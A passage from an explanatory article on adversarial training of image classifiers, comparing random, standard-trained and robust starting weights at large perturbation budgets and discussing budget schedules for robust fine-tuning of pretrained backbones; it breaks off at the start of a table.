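# Standard-trained weights as a starting point for adversarial training, and how adversarially trained weights differ

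## What is adversarial training, and why might its starting weights matter?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to make the network err. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts step by step. The starting weights are usually random, but a run can also begin from the weights of a network already trained on unaltered pictures (a standard start) or from weights produced by earlier adversarial training (a robust start).

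Adversarial training addresses a weakness of classifiers, which are easy to fool with small changes to their inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and moved its pixel values up or down by .007 on the scale that the classifier GoogLeNet used internally. That is the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image file. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. They also fool very simple models. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the attacked digits wrong, though this attack changed each pixel by a larger amount.

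Training on random noise of the same size does not help much, because random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Without special training, the network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with two kinds of noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

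### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the alteration. Here it caps the change to each pixel. If δ is the list of changes, no entry may exceed ε in absolute value, which is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Some experiments instead cap the overall length of δ (the ℓ2 norm), and budgets in the two norms are not comparable.

The number also means little without the scale of the pixel values. MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, usually has pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual budget is 0.3, so the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 30% of the full range. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget there is 8 of those levels, or about 0.031 (8/255) on the 0-to-1 scale. The MNIST budget can be nearly ten times larger because most of its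 pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the digits after large shifts towards grey.

On MNIST, ε has a natural ceiling of 0.5, at which the attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and leave nothing to classify. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, aimed for about 0.4. Anything above roughly 0.35 counts as large, because ordinary adversarial training stalled there for them. On CIFAR-10 they treated 16/255 and 32/255 as large, and later results support this. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a mid-sized network with ordinary adversarial training classified 46.95% of attacked images correctly at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with the 10% it would score by giving the same answer every time.

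Even an attack limited to 8/255 can change what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about one in ten attacked images no longer fits its original label.

### The objective and one training step

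Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form by putting a maximisation inside that minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

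Here x is an image, y its correct label, and ρ the adversarial loss. The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer part finds the weights that minimize ρ. Three groups had written down similar objectives in 2015, but with single-step attacks. The formula is appealing because it covers a whole class of attacks. If ρ is close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

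In practice one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels so as to raise the current network's loss.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights so as to lower the loss on them.
4. Discard the attacked images. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated network.

If the attack takes k steps, training takes about k + 1 times as long as usual. Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a modern network, because its loss has kinks and the attack finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments here, and the adversarial loss still fell steadily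 in their runs.

### Two attacks, one much stronger

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst possible perturbation. The method came from an argument that networks are close to linear.

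Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Proj pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels each in training and 20 steps in their hardest test. PGD can change direction where the loss bends inside the budget, while FGSM keeps going in a direction that was right only at the start. Mądry and colleagues' results for one wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much this matters. Each figure is the share of test images that the network classified correctly.

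| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row, trained on FGSM examples, did better on FGSM-attacked images than on untouched ones, but got every image wrong under PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to FGSM producing a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can fit without becoming robust to others. They add that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD. This fits more recent results in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where FGSM-trained networks kept 61.58% accuracy under strong attack at 4/255 but 0.00% at 16/255, while still classifying 74.61% of clean images correctly at the larger budget.

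### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit. Researchers can measure clean accuracy exactly, but their published figures for robust accuracy are upper bounds because they cannot test every possible alteration. They count an image as robust if the attacks they ran on it failed, and a better attack might have succeeded.

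Gradient-based attacks work only if the gradient points towards damaging perturbations. Training sometimes leaves a network with gradients that are useless for this purpose, even though damaging perturbations still exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a network look much more robust than it is because the attack fails.

Shaeiri and colleagues found a clear example of this on MNIST at ε = 0.5, where no classifier should be able to beat random guessing. Their network had 80% accuracy against the PGD attack they used in training. Its accuracy fell to 30% when the attack took 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when the attack followed the actual gradient instead of only its sign. The same attacks barely lowered the accuracy of their network for ε = 0.4, which is much better evidence of that network's robustness than its original score.

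For this reason, researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them as two versions of PGD with different loss functions, a third attack called FAB, and Square, a black-box attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under a 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

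AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, as it did with the current record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top robust accuracy as 75.28%, for a network with an added component, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal features. But RobustBench, the public leaderboard, notes that an attack adapted to get gradients past MeanSparse lowers this to 73.10%. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the original network without MeanSparse, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean accuracy. So 73.71% is the best figure that has held up, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks that model first. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The 98 robust models that Bunzel compared have a far lower average robust accuracy, 53.44%. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49%, while the best standard-trained networks reach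 99.5%.

### Why the start might matter

Training changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, shaped like a single bowl, training from any start would lead to the same lowest loss. A deep network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches, so runs from different starts can end in different places, some with high loss. The choice of starting weights, called the initialisation, can therefore decide the result. As Shaeiri and colleagues point out, nobody fully understands why standard training from random weights reaches near-zero loss so dependably, and there is even less theoretical assurance that adversarial training will do so.

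Adversarial training has a different loss landscape from standard training. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish the loss on clean inputs from the loss on the worst inputs within a perturbation budget. The same weights can have a low clean loss and a high adversarial loss. For example, the standard-trained network in the table above correctly classifies 95.2% of clean images but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Since adversarial training minimizes the adversarial loss, it is not obvious in advance whether standard-trained weights are a better or worse starting point than random ones. The features the network has already learned might be useful, or it might have to unlearn them.

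The training inputs also change as the weights change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θx becomes more negative. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker may pick any x between 0.4 and 1.6. The worst choice is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when θ is negative. When θ falls below zero during training, the input therefore jumps from 1.6 to 0.4, and the slope of the loss with respect to θ jumps from 0.8 to 0.2. If the input stayed at 1, the slope would pass through 0.5 without a jump. The slope can also jump in large networks, and the possible size of the jump grows with the budget.

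Adversarial training can still succeed despite these difficulties. At the usual budgets, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and their wide CIFAR-10 network learned to classify 100% of the attacked training images correctly. Their smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label, although standard training could make those same networks accurate. A run may therefore fail because the network is too small or the budget is too large, and one has to rule out both before attributing the failure to the starting weights.

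There is some evidence that standard-trained weights are a poor starting point for adversarial training at large perturbation budgets. Shaeiri and colleagues reported that training at these budgets failed from random and standard-trained weights but worked from robust ones, and they took this as a sign that the two kinds of trained weights are "inherently different". If they are right, this is a practical problem. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust. Robust pretraining takes a lot of compute, so standard-trained weights are often the only practical starting point.

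When adversarial training starts from standard-trained weights, is a robust solution impossible to reach, or does the usual procedure just tend not to find it? If robust weights are a better starting point, which of their measurable differences from standard weights makes them better?

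## What happens at a large budget from random, standard and robust starting weights?

Adversarial training can work well at one budget and fail completely at a slightly larger one. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, found this on MNIST while testing an attack on the network released by Mądry and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues had trained that network only on perturbations up to 0.3, so Sharma and Chen trained the same design again, apparently from random weights, at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The network trained at 0.3 correctly classified 98.16% of clean test images and 91.14% of attacked ones, but for the network trained at 0.4 both figures were 11.35%.

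Six of the seven runs from 0.4 upwards ended at 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test images, so those networks had almost certainly become constant classifiers that called every image a 1. The run at 0.7 ended at 10.28%, the share of 7s. The runs at 0.5 and above had to fail, because 0.5 is the ceiling for MNIST. The failure at 0.4 is surprising, because a black pixel (0) can rise only to 0.4 and a white one (1) can fall only to 0.6, which leaves the digit readable. Sharma and Chen thought the failure understandable because people can plainly see changes that large.

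### Random starts

Shaeiri and colleagues asked whether such failures mean that no robust solution exists, or only that training does not find one. They first reproduced the failure. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) of 0.001. The attack took 20 steps of size 0.05 within a budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for 150 epochs while lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.

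The adversarial loss on the training images stopped falling once the budget went above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks were therefore failing to learn robust answers even for the images they trained on, rather than learning them and failing to generalise.

Shaeiri and colleagues then tried to rescue the MNIST run at 0.4 by changing its settings:

- Adam, and plain gradient descent with and without momentum, each at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001
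- batches of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 10,000 images
- a larger network, ResNet-18, with several optimisers
- Glorot initialisation, a common rule for scaling random starting weights
- PGD with other step sizes and numbers of steps

None of this worked. Training on FGSM examples seemed to succeed at 0.4, but only through gradient masking.

They concluded that training a robust network at a budget of 0.4 is not feasible from random weights, but their search was too narrow to fully support this. They mostly changed one setting at a time, and they list no learning rate below 0.001 and no run longer than 30 epochs. They searched only on MNIST, so there is less evidence that the CIFAR-10 failure would persist under other settings.

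### Robust starts

To fix this, they took a network already trained at a smaller budget and trained it for five more epochs at the larger one. They kept the same settings, except that on CIFAR-10 they switched off data augmentation, the harmless random changes that training usually makes to the pictures. They raised the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.35 to 0.45 on MNIST, and from 8/255 to 16/255 and to 32/255 on CIFAR-10. The training loss fell in all four cases.

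The tables below give the share of test images each network classified correctly. The attack was PGD with 200 steps. The "gradual increase" row is for a different method, covered later.

| MNIST network | Clean | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust start, 0.3 → 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradual increase, 0 → 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Baseline: adversarial training at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |

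| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust start, 8/255 → 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Robust start, 8/255 → 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| Baseline: adversarial training at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |

On MNIST, five epochs raised accuracy at a budget of 0.4 from 15% to 90% without lowering clean accuracy. The network also classified about 60% of images correctly under a different kind of attack, which limits the overall length of the perturbation (an ℓ2 budget of 5), compared with 30% for the baseline.

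On CIFAR-10 the gains are much smaller and come with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The network trained for 32/255 scored 16% under attack at that budget, where a constant classifier would score 10%. It classified only 33% of clean images correctly, which is lower than the baseline's accuracy under attack at 8/255. The network did learn something, but it is hardly a usable classifier. Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks because the networks' accuracy was already low. But low accuracy is a reason to run them, since a slightly better attack could remove most of the six-point lead over a constant classifier.

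The baselines also favor the method, since a network trained at 8/255 isn't expected to resist attacks at 16/255. The natural comparison is a network trained at 16/255 from random weights, but the tables don't include one. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports a result close to this comparison, using ordinary PGD training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, presumably from random weights as is usual. The network correctly classified 64.93% of clean images and 26.73% of images under a strong gradient attack at 16/255. Training at 8/255 instead gave 81.12% and 15.77%.

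So ordinary training at 16/255 did not collapse in their experiments. It reached 26.73%, not far below the 32% that Shaeiri and colleagues got from a robust start. The two figures come from different attacks, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. This result doesn't quite contradict Shaeiri and colleagues, who put the point of failure above roughly 16/255, but it does make 16/255 weak evidence that a robust start is needed.

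The result also depends on the training method. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. When Addepalli and colleagues raised its training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.27% to 10.10%.

Addepalli and colleagues also tested the robust start, with five epochs at 16/255 after training at 8/255. The resulting network classified 17.81% of attacked images correctly at 16/255, compared with 18.18% for ordinary PGD training. This does not really contradict Shaeiri and colleagues' result, because Addepalli and colleagues tuned every method to reach about 80% clean accuracy and reported the best version of each, whereas the clean accuracy of Shaeiri and colleagues' network had dropped to 75%. The result shows only that the robust start gave no clear advantage at 16/255 when clean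 accuracy had to stay high.

### The claim about standard starts

Shaeiri and colleagues discuss standard starts in only one sentence. They report that "Initializations based on the standard trained models are also observed to be ineffective", infer that the two kinds of weights are "inherently different", and cite Goodfellow and colleagues. They support the remark with no table, figure or protocol, and do not specify the dataset, budget, learning rate or length of adversarial training behind it. The closest detail is in their general description of the setup, where standard training on MNIST lasts five epochs. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote six years earlier and did not run this experiment.

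The observation may well be correct. Random starts failed in the same setup, and it would not be surprising if standard starts did too. But that failure would not show that standard-trained weights are different in any deeper sense, because the size of the jump in budget could also explain it. A robust start at 0.3 needs only a one-third increase to reach 0.4, while a standard-trained network goes from no attack at all to 0.4. The 8/255 → 32/255 run shows that the loss can still fall after a fourfold increase, but no run tested a robust start at a very small budget, such as 0.05 on MNIST.

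A proper test would compare all three starts on the same network and would have to control at least the following:

- Total training. A robust start at 0.4 has had 35 epochs of adversarial training in all, and a random start 30. If the standard start got only the five-epoch extension, it had far less than either.
- The learning rate. Each start needs its own search, because a rate that suits random weights may wreck trained ones, or be too timid to move them.
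- The size of the jump. Each start should face both an immediate switch to the full budget and a gradual increase.
- Data augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the strength of the training attack, which should be the same throughout.
- Chance. Several runs per start would show whether a failure is typical.

The outcomes to report would be adversarial loss on training images and robust accuracy under strong attacks. The loss shows whether training made any progress, and the strong attacks guard against mistaking gradient masking for robustness. It would also help to check for constant classifiers, which give every image the same label, because that failure is different from learning slowly.

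### Raising the budget gradually

Shaeiri and colleagues' own second method, iterative adversarial training, weakens the claim about standard weights. It starts with random weights and a budget of 0, and raises the budget by 0.01 per epoch. On MNIST this reached 91% at a budget of 0.4, slightly better than the robust start. They suggest raising the budget until the training loss suddenly jumps.

In its first epochs this method is nearly standard training, because a perturbation of 0.01 barely changes a digit. The network still goes on to reach weights that are robust at 0.4, without a robust start. This suggests that training can reach robust weights from standard ones, and that the likelier problem is the sudden switch to a large budget. The original claim could still hold if a network after one or two epochs is easier to change than one that has finished standard training. Running the same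 gradual increase from a fully trained standard network would settle this for MNIST and take little compute.

Gradually increasing the budget worked less well on CIFAR-10 for Shaeiri and colleagues. They tried linear, exponential and other schedules, and the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Two years earlier, however, *MMA Training* (2018) had reported success with a gradual schedule on CIFAR-10. PGD training failed at a constant budget of 24/255 but succeeded when the budget rose linearly from 0 to 24/255 over 50 epochs. At 8/255 and 16/255, the gradual version did about as well as constant-budget training or better. The proposed explanation is that PGD training does not necessarily increase the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network changes its answer, when the budget is larger than the margin. A gradual increase can avoid that situation.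 The two groups' results are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly which schedules Shaeiri and colleagues ran, but their failure does not show that gradual schedules can't work on CIFAR-10.

Another option is to keep the budget fixed and start with an easier attack. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), the attack on an image stops soon after the network starts to misclassify it, and continues for longer past that point as training proceeds. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a network with this method at 16/255, it had 75.27% clean accuracy and 22.93% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Compared with ordinary PGD training at 16/255, clean accuracy was about ten points higher and robust accuracy about four points lower.

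Addepalli and colleagues also use a schedule in their method. It trains at a quarter of the final budget for the first quarter of the epochs, then raises the budget steadily until the end. They cite Shaeiri and colleagues' observation that an increasing budget makes training more stable. That observation from the 2020 work has held up better than the remark about standard weights.

### A random start that works at 0.4

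Liu and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4, and it learned, reaching a clean error of 1.56%. The claim that random starts cannot work at this budget on MNIST is therefore not true in general. The table gives the network's error under increasingly strong attacks, next to the error of the same network trained with a budget that rose linearly from 0 to 0.4. These are averages over several runs.

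| Attack at 0.4 | Constant budget | Budget rising from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 8.58% | 6.69% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.86% | 8.79% |
| AutoPGD (adjusts its own step size), 100 steps | 15.18% | 13.91% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 tries | 19.58% | 17.05% |

The constant-budget network reached about 89% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Shaeiri and colleagues' network, trained from robust starting weights, reached 90% under 200-step PGD. The one-point gap is not meaningful because the attacks and networks differ, but training from random weights clearly did not get stuck at 11% accuracy.

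Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the network more often than any gradient attack did. This usually means that the gradients are somewhat misleading, so 80.4% is a safer estimate of robust accuracy than 91.4%. The 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues report may also be too high, since they did not run Square Attack. In this setup, training already worked without the gradual increase, which improved robust accuracy under every attack, but by less than three points.

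The learning rate is an obvious candidate for why Liu and colleagues succeeded where Shaeiri and colleagues failed. Liu and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest value that Shaeiri and colleagues tried, because it gave the best results at a constant budget. They also tried higher final rates at a budget of 0.4, with five runs each, raising the rate from 0 over the first ten epochs. At 0.0003 and 0.001, the results varied widely and some runs failed to converge. Shaeiri and colleagues' default was 0.001 without a warm-up, so their failure is roughly what one would expect from Liu and colleagues' results.

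Besides using a different learning rate, Liu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 30, tuned the weight decay, and attacked with 50 steps of 0.01, where Shaeiri and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.05. Any of these differences might have contributed. Network width also matters. When Liu and colleagues cut their LeNet to a quarter or an eighth of its width, training at a constant 0.4 failed even at the low learning rate, but gradually increasing the budget still worked. Sharma and Chen give no learning rate for their retraining, so it's unclear whether the learning rate also explains their failure at 0.4.

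Training at 0.4 from random weights is better described as fragile than infeasible, since it works with a wide enough network and the right settings but fails easily otherwise. Starting from robust weights or increasing the budget gradually works under settings where direct training fails, so the practical advantage of these methods is that they find a solution more reliably. Random starts also fail at a learning rate of 0.001, so if the experiment behind the remark about standard starts used that rate, its result would be weak evidence about standard weights in particular.

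### How large a budget is feasible?

Some budgets are too large for adversarial training to succeed from any starting weights. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so no network can classify more than 11.35% of the test set correctly under attack.

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at a budget of 0.5, starting from robust weights trained at 0.3. It seemed to be 80% accurate until the stronger attacks described earlier reduced this to between 14% and 20%. Even these figures are above the highest accuracy possible at this budget, so the attacks still missed some adversarial examples. The successful attack on this network multiplied the raw gradient by 50,000 at each step, which indicates how small the gradients were.

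Shaeiri and colleagues ran twelve robustness checks on the networks for 0.4 and 0.5. They restarted PGD from ten random points, ran it for 2,000 steps, aimed it at each wrong class in turn, and transferred attacks from other networks. They also tried 100 million random perturbations per image and a gradient-free attack called ZOO with its default settings. The network for 0.5 passed every check even though it cannot be robust, so passing them is poor evidence that the network for 0.4 is robust. Better evidence is that the network for 0.4 also withstood the two attacks that broke the network for 0.5, PGD with smaller steps and PGD with the raw gradient.

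They traced this to the training attack, which took coarse steps of 0.05. The network had learned to defeat that particular attack. When they repeated the training with 200 steps of 0.005, the final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and accuracy under the training attack fell from 80% to 30%. They expected that an even more exact attack would make training at 0.5 fail altogether, as it should.

To find out where the limit lies in principle, Shaeiri and colleagues analysed a simplified version of MNIST. There are two classes, and each has a template in which every pixel is either −1 or 1. Each pixel of an image matches its class template with probability 1/2 + t and has the opposite value otherwise. Without an attacker, the best classifier picks whichever template agrees with more pixels. Let R₀ be its error rate. With an attacker, the lowest possible error is

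$$R_\varepsilon=\begin{cases}R_0 & \text{if } \varepsilon<1\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \text{if } \varepsilon\ge 1\end{cases}$$

Every pixel in the original image is −1 or 1. If ε is below 1, the attacker cannot change any pixel's sign, so rounding each pixel to −1 or 1 before classification recovers the original image exactly. If ε is 1 or more, the attacker can set every pixel to 0, which removes all information about the class. Because these pixels span a range of 2, a budget of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual MNIST scale of 0 to 1.

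Suppose the templates differ in three pixels and each pixel is right 80% of the time. The best classifier errs when at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4%. The attacker cannot raise this error rate until the budget reaches 1, when the rate jumps to 50%.

The theorem does not carry over exactly to real digits, which have grey edges, ten classes and pixels that depend on one another. But most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and for those the same rounding trick works at any budget below 0.5, which is consistent with the experiments. If a network can reach 90%, or even 80%, at a budget of 0.4, then good weights exist, and its failure to learn at that budget from a bad start is a failure of optimisation.

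Other kinds of data have no such cliff. In a second model the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of width σ whose centres lie a distance D apart, and the attacker may move a point by a total length ε. The lowest possible error, assuming a continuous decision boundary, is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D+2\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 4σ the error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at ε = σ, and 50% at ε = 2σ, when the attacker can move a point halfway to the other centre. Each increase in the budget costs some accuracy, whatever the training method. Shaeiri and colleagues also proved that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. That is a statement about the worst case, though, and doesn't imply that image datasets are hard in this way.

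CIFAR-10 has no known ceiling of this kind, and its pictures stop looking like their original class well before they turn a uniform grey. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. They write that attacks at 32/255 often change the label a person would give, and they consider robustness at that budget practically irrelevant. High-contrast pictures tend to stay recognisable at larger budgets than low-contrast ones, so there is no single cut-off. Adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog" for every altered picture of a frog, including those that now look like deer. Some of the low accuracy at 32/255 therefore probably comes from the task itself, and better starting weights could not remove that part.

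## Do standard pretrained models make good starting points for robust fine-tuning?

People who need a robust classifier for a particular task usually start with a backbone, a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, rather than with random weights. They then train it further on their own smaller dataset, which is called robust fine-tuning when that further training is adversarial. Often the only backbone available is a standard-trained one, so it matters in practice whether that is a good enough starting point.

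The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 kept the same task throughout. In robust fine-tuning the task changes. For example, a backbone that learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes might have to tell 100 kinds of aircraft apart. Its output layer no longer fits, so a new one with random weights replaces it, and the starting point is part standard-trained and part random. Training is also short. FGVC-Aircraft, a common test, has only 3,334 training images in the usual split for this work, so in fifty epochs the network processes about 167,000 images, the equivalent of just over three epochs on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets are ordinary, usually 4/255 or 8/255.

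### Fixed budgets and the delayed start

Ngnawé and colleagues tested six standard backbones. Two are transformers (ViT and Swin), which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Two are convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50). The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, were trained with CLIP to match pictures with their captions, using about two billion pairs from the web. The new tasks were Caltech-256 (257 kinds of object), CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Stanford Cars (196 models) and FGVC-Aircraft. Each run updated all the weights for 50 epochs. The attack was AutoPGD (APGD), with 7 steps in training and 10 in testing.

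Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Swin and ViT by up to 14% compared with fine-tuning without an attack. At 4/255, the smallest drop on any dataset was 10%, and the worst runs ended below 5% clean accuracy. The task affected clean accuracy more than the backbone did. Averaged over all six backbones at 4/255, clean accuracy was 65.42% on Caltech and 6.37% on Aircraft.

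The networks also began to learn late. Validation accuracy rises from the first epoch in ordinary fine-tuning, but in robust fine-tuning it stayed near chance for a long time. Ngnawé and colleagues defined the start of learning as the first epoch in which clean validation accuracy passes 5%. At a perturbation size of 4/255, this came around epoch 10 on Caltech, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Swin's final clean accuracy was 79.97% on Caltech, 60.2% on Cars and 7.7% on Aircraft. Across their runs, the length of the delay and the size of the final shortfall had a correlation above 90%.

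For about the first 20 epochs on Cars, Swin's loss on clean images was almost equal to its loss on attacked ones. This would be expected if the network's output hardly depended on the image.

### Bad weights or too few epochs?

The delay could mean that standard weights are a bad starting point, or only that 50 epochs are too few. We can't tell which from the correlation, because a network that starts learning at epoch 30 has 20 epochs left whatever caused the delay. It also learns more slowly in those epochs, because the learning rate followed a cosine curve, which falls to about a third of its peak by epoch 30 if it ends at zero. Ngnawé and colleagues did not train for longer than 50 epochs at a fixed budget.

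Their budget schedule gives better evidence, because it keeps the starting weights and the number of epochs and changes only the budget. It has two hinges, at epochs T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37:

1. Up to epoch 12, fine-tune on clean pictures, with a budget of zero.
2. From epoch 12 to epoch 37, raise the budget in equal steps to the target.
3. From epoch 37 to the end, train at the full target budget.

As a formula, the budget at epoch t is α(t) times the target, where

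$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 25 is 13/25 of the target, or about 2/255. Ngnawé and colleagues chose epoch 12 because Swin took 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final validation accuracy on Aircraft, and epoch 37 because that was roughly the average delay at a fixed budget. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed-budget runs and reused those values with the schedule, so the schedule had no tuning advantage.

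The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for some of their runs.

| Backbone, task, target | Fixed budget | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars, 4/255 | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Swin, Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech, 4/255 | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% |
| Swin, Dogs, 4/255 | 61.9% / 26.9% | 72.7% / 24.3% |
| ConvNeXt, CUB, 8/255 | 5.0% / 2.3% | 80.7% / 24.3% |
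| Swin, Dogs, 8/255 | 46.1% / 11.1% | 60.5% / 8.7% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 pairings of backbone and task, at both budgets. But at 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine pairings, all on Caltech, CUB or Dogs, where the fixed-budget run had already learned the task reasonably well. On Cars and Aircraft, the schedule always gave higher robust accuracy. The schedule therefore mainly helps runs that would otherwise learn almost nothing. In the other runs, it raised clean accuracy but usually lowered robust accuracy slightly.

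Ngnawé and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness. For Swin on Dogs at 4/255, this rose from 44.17% to 48.50%, even though accuracy at the full budget fell. The measure is appropriate when attackers often use less than the full budget, but it also includes clean accuracy, so it was bound to favour the schedule.

Gradient masking does not explain the gains, since robust accuracy fell only slightly under a stronger attack. For Swin trained with the schedule on Cars at 4/255, it was 43.2% against APGD and 42.0% against the stronger AutoAttack.

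The pretrained weights alone are unlikely to explain these failures. Both methods started from the same weights, but the scheduled one found a good robust solution for CLIP ConvNeXt on Cars while the other ended close to chance. Too little training at the target budget doesn't explain the failures either, since the failed runs had 50 epochs of it and the scheduled runs had 13.

Changing the two hinges helps to separate the possible causes. These are the results for Swin on Cars at 4/255, again with clean accuracy first:

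| Clean training until | Full budget from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
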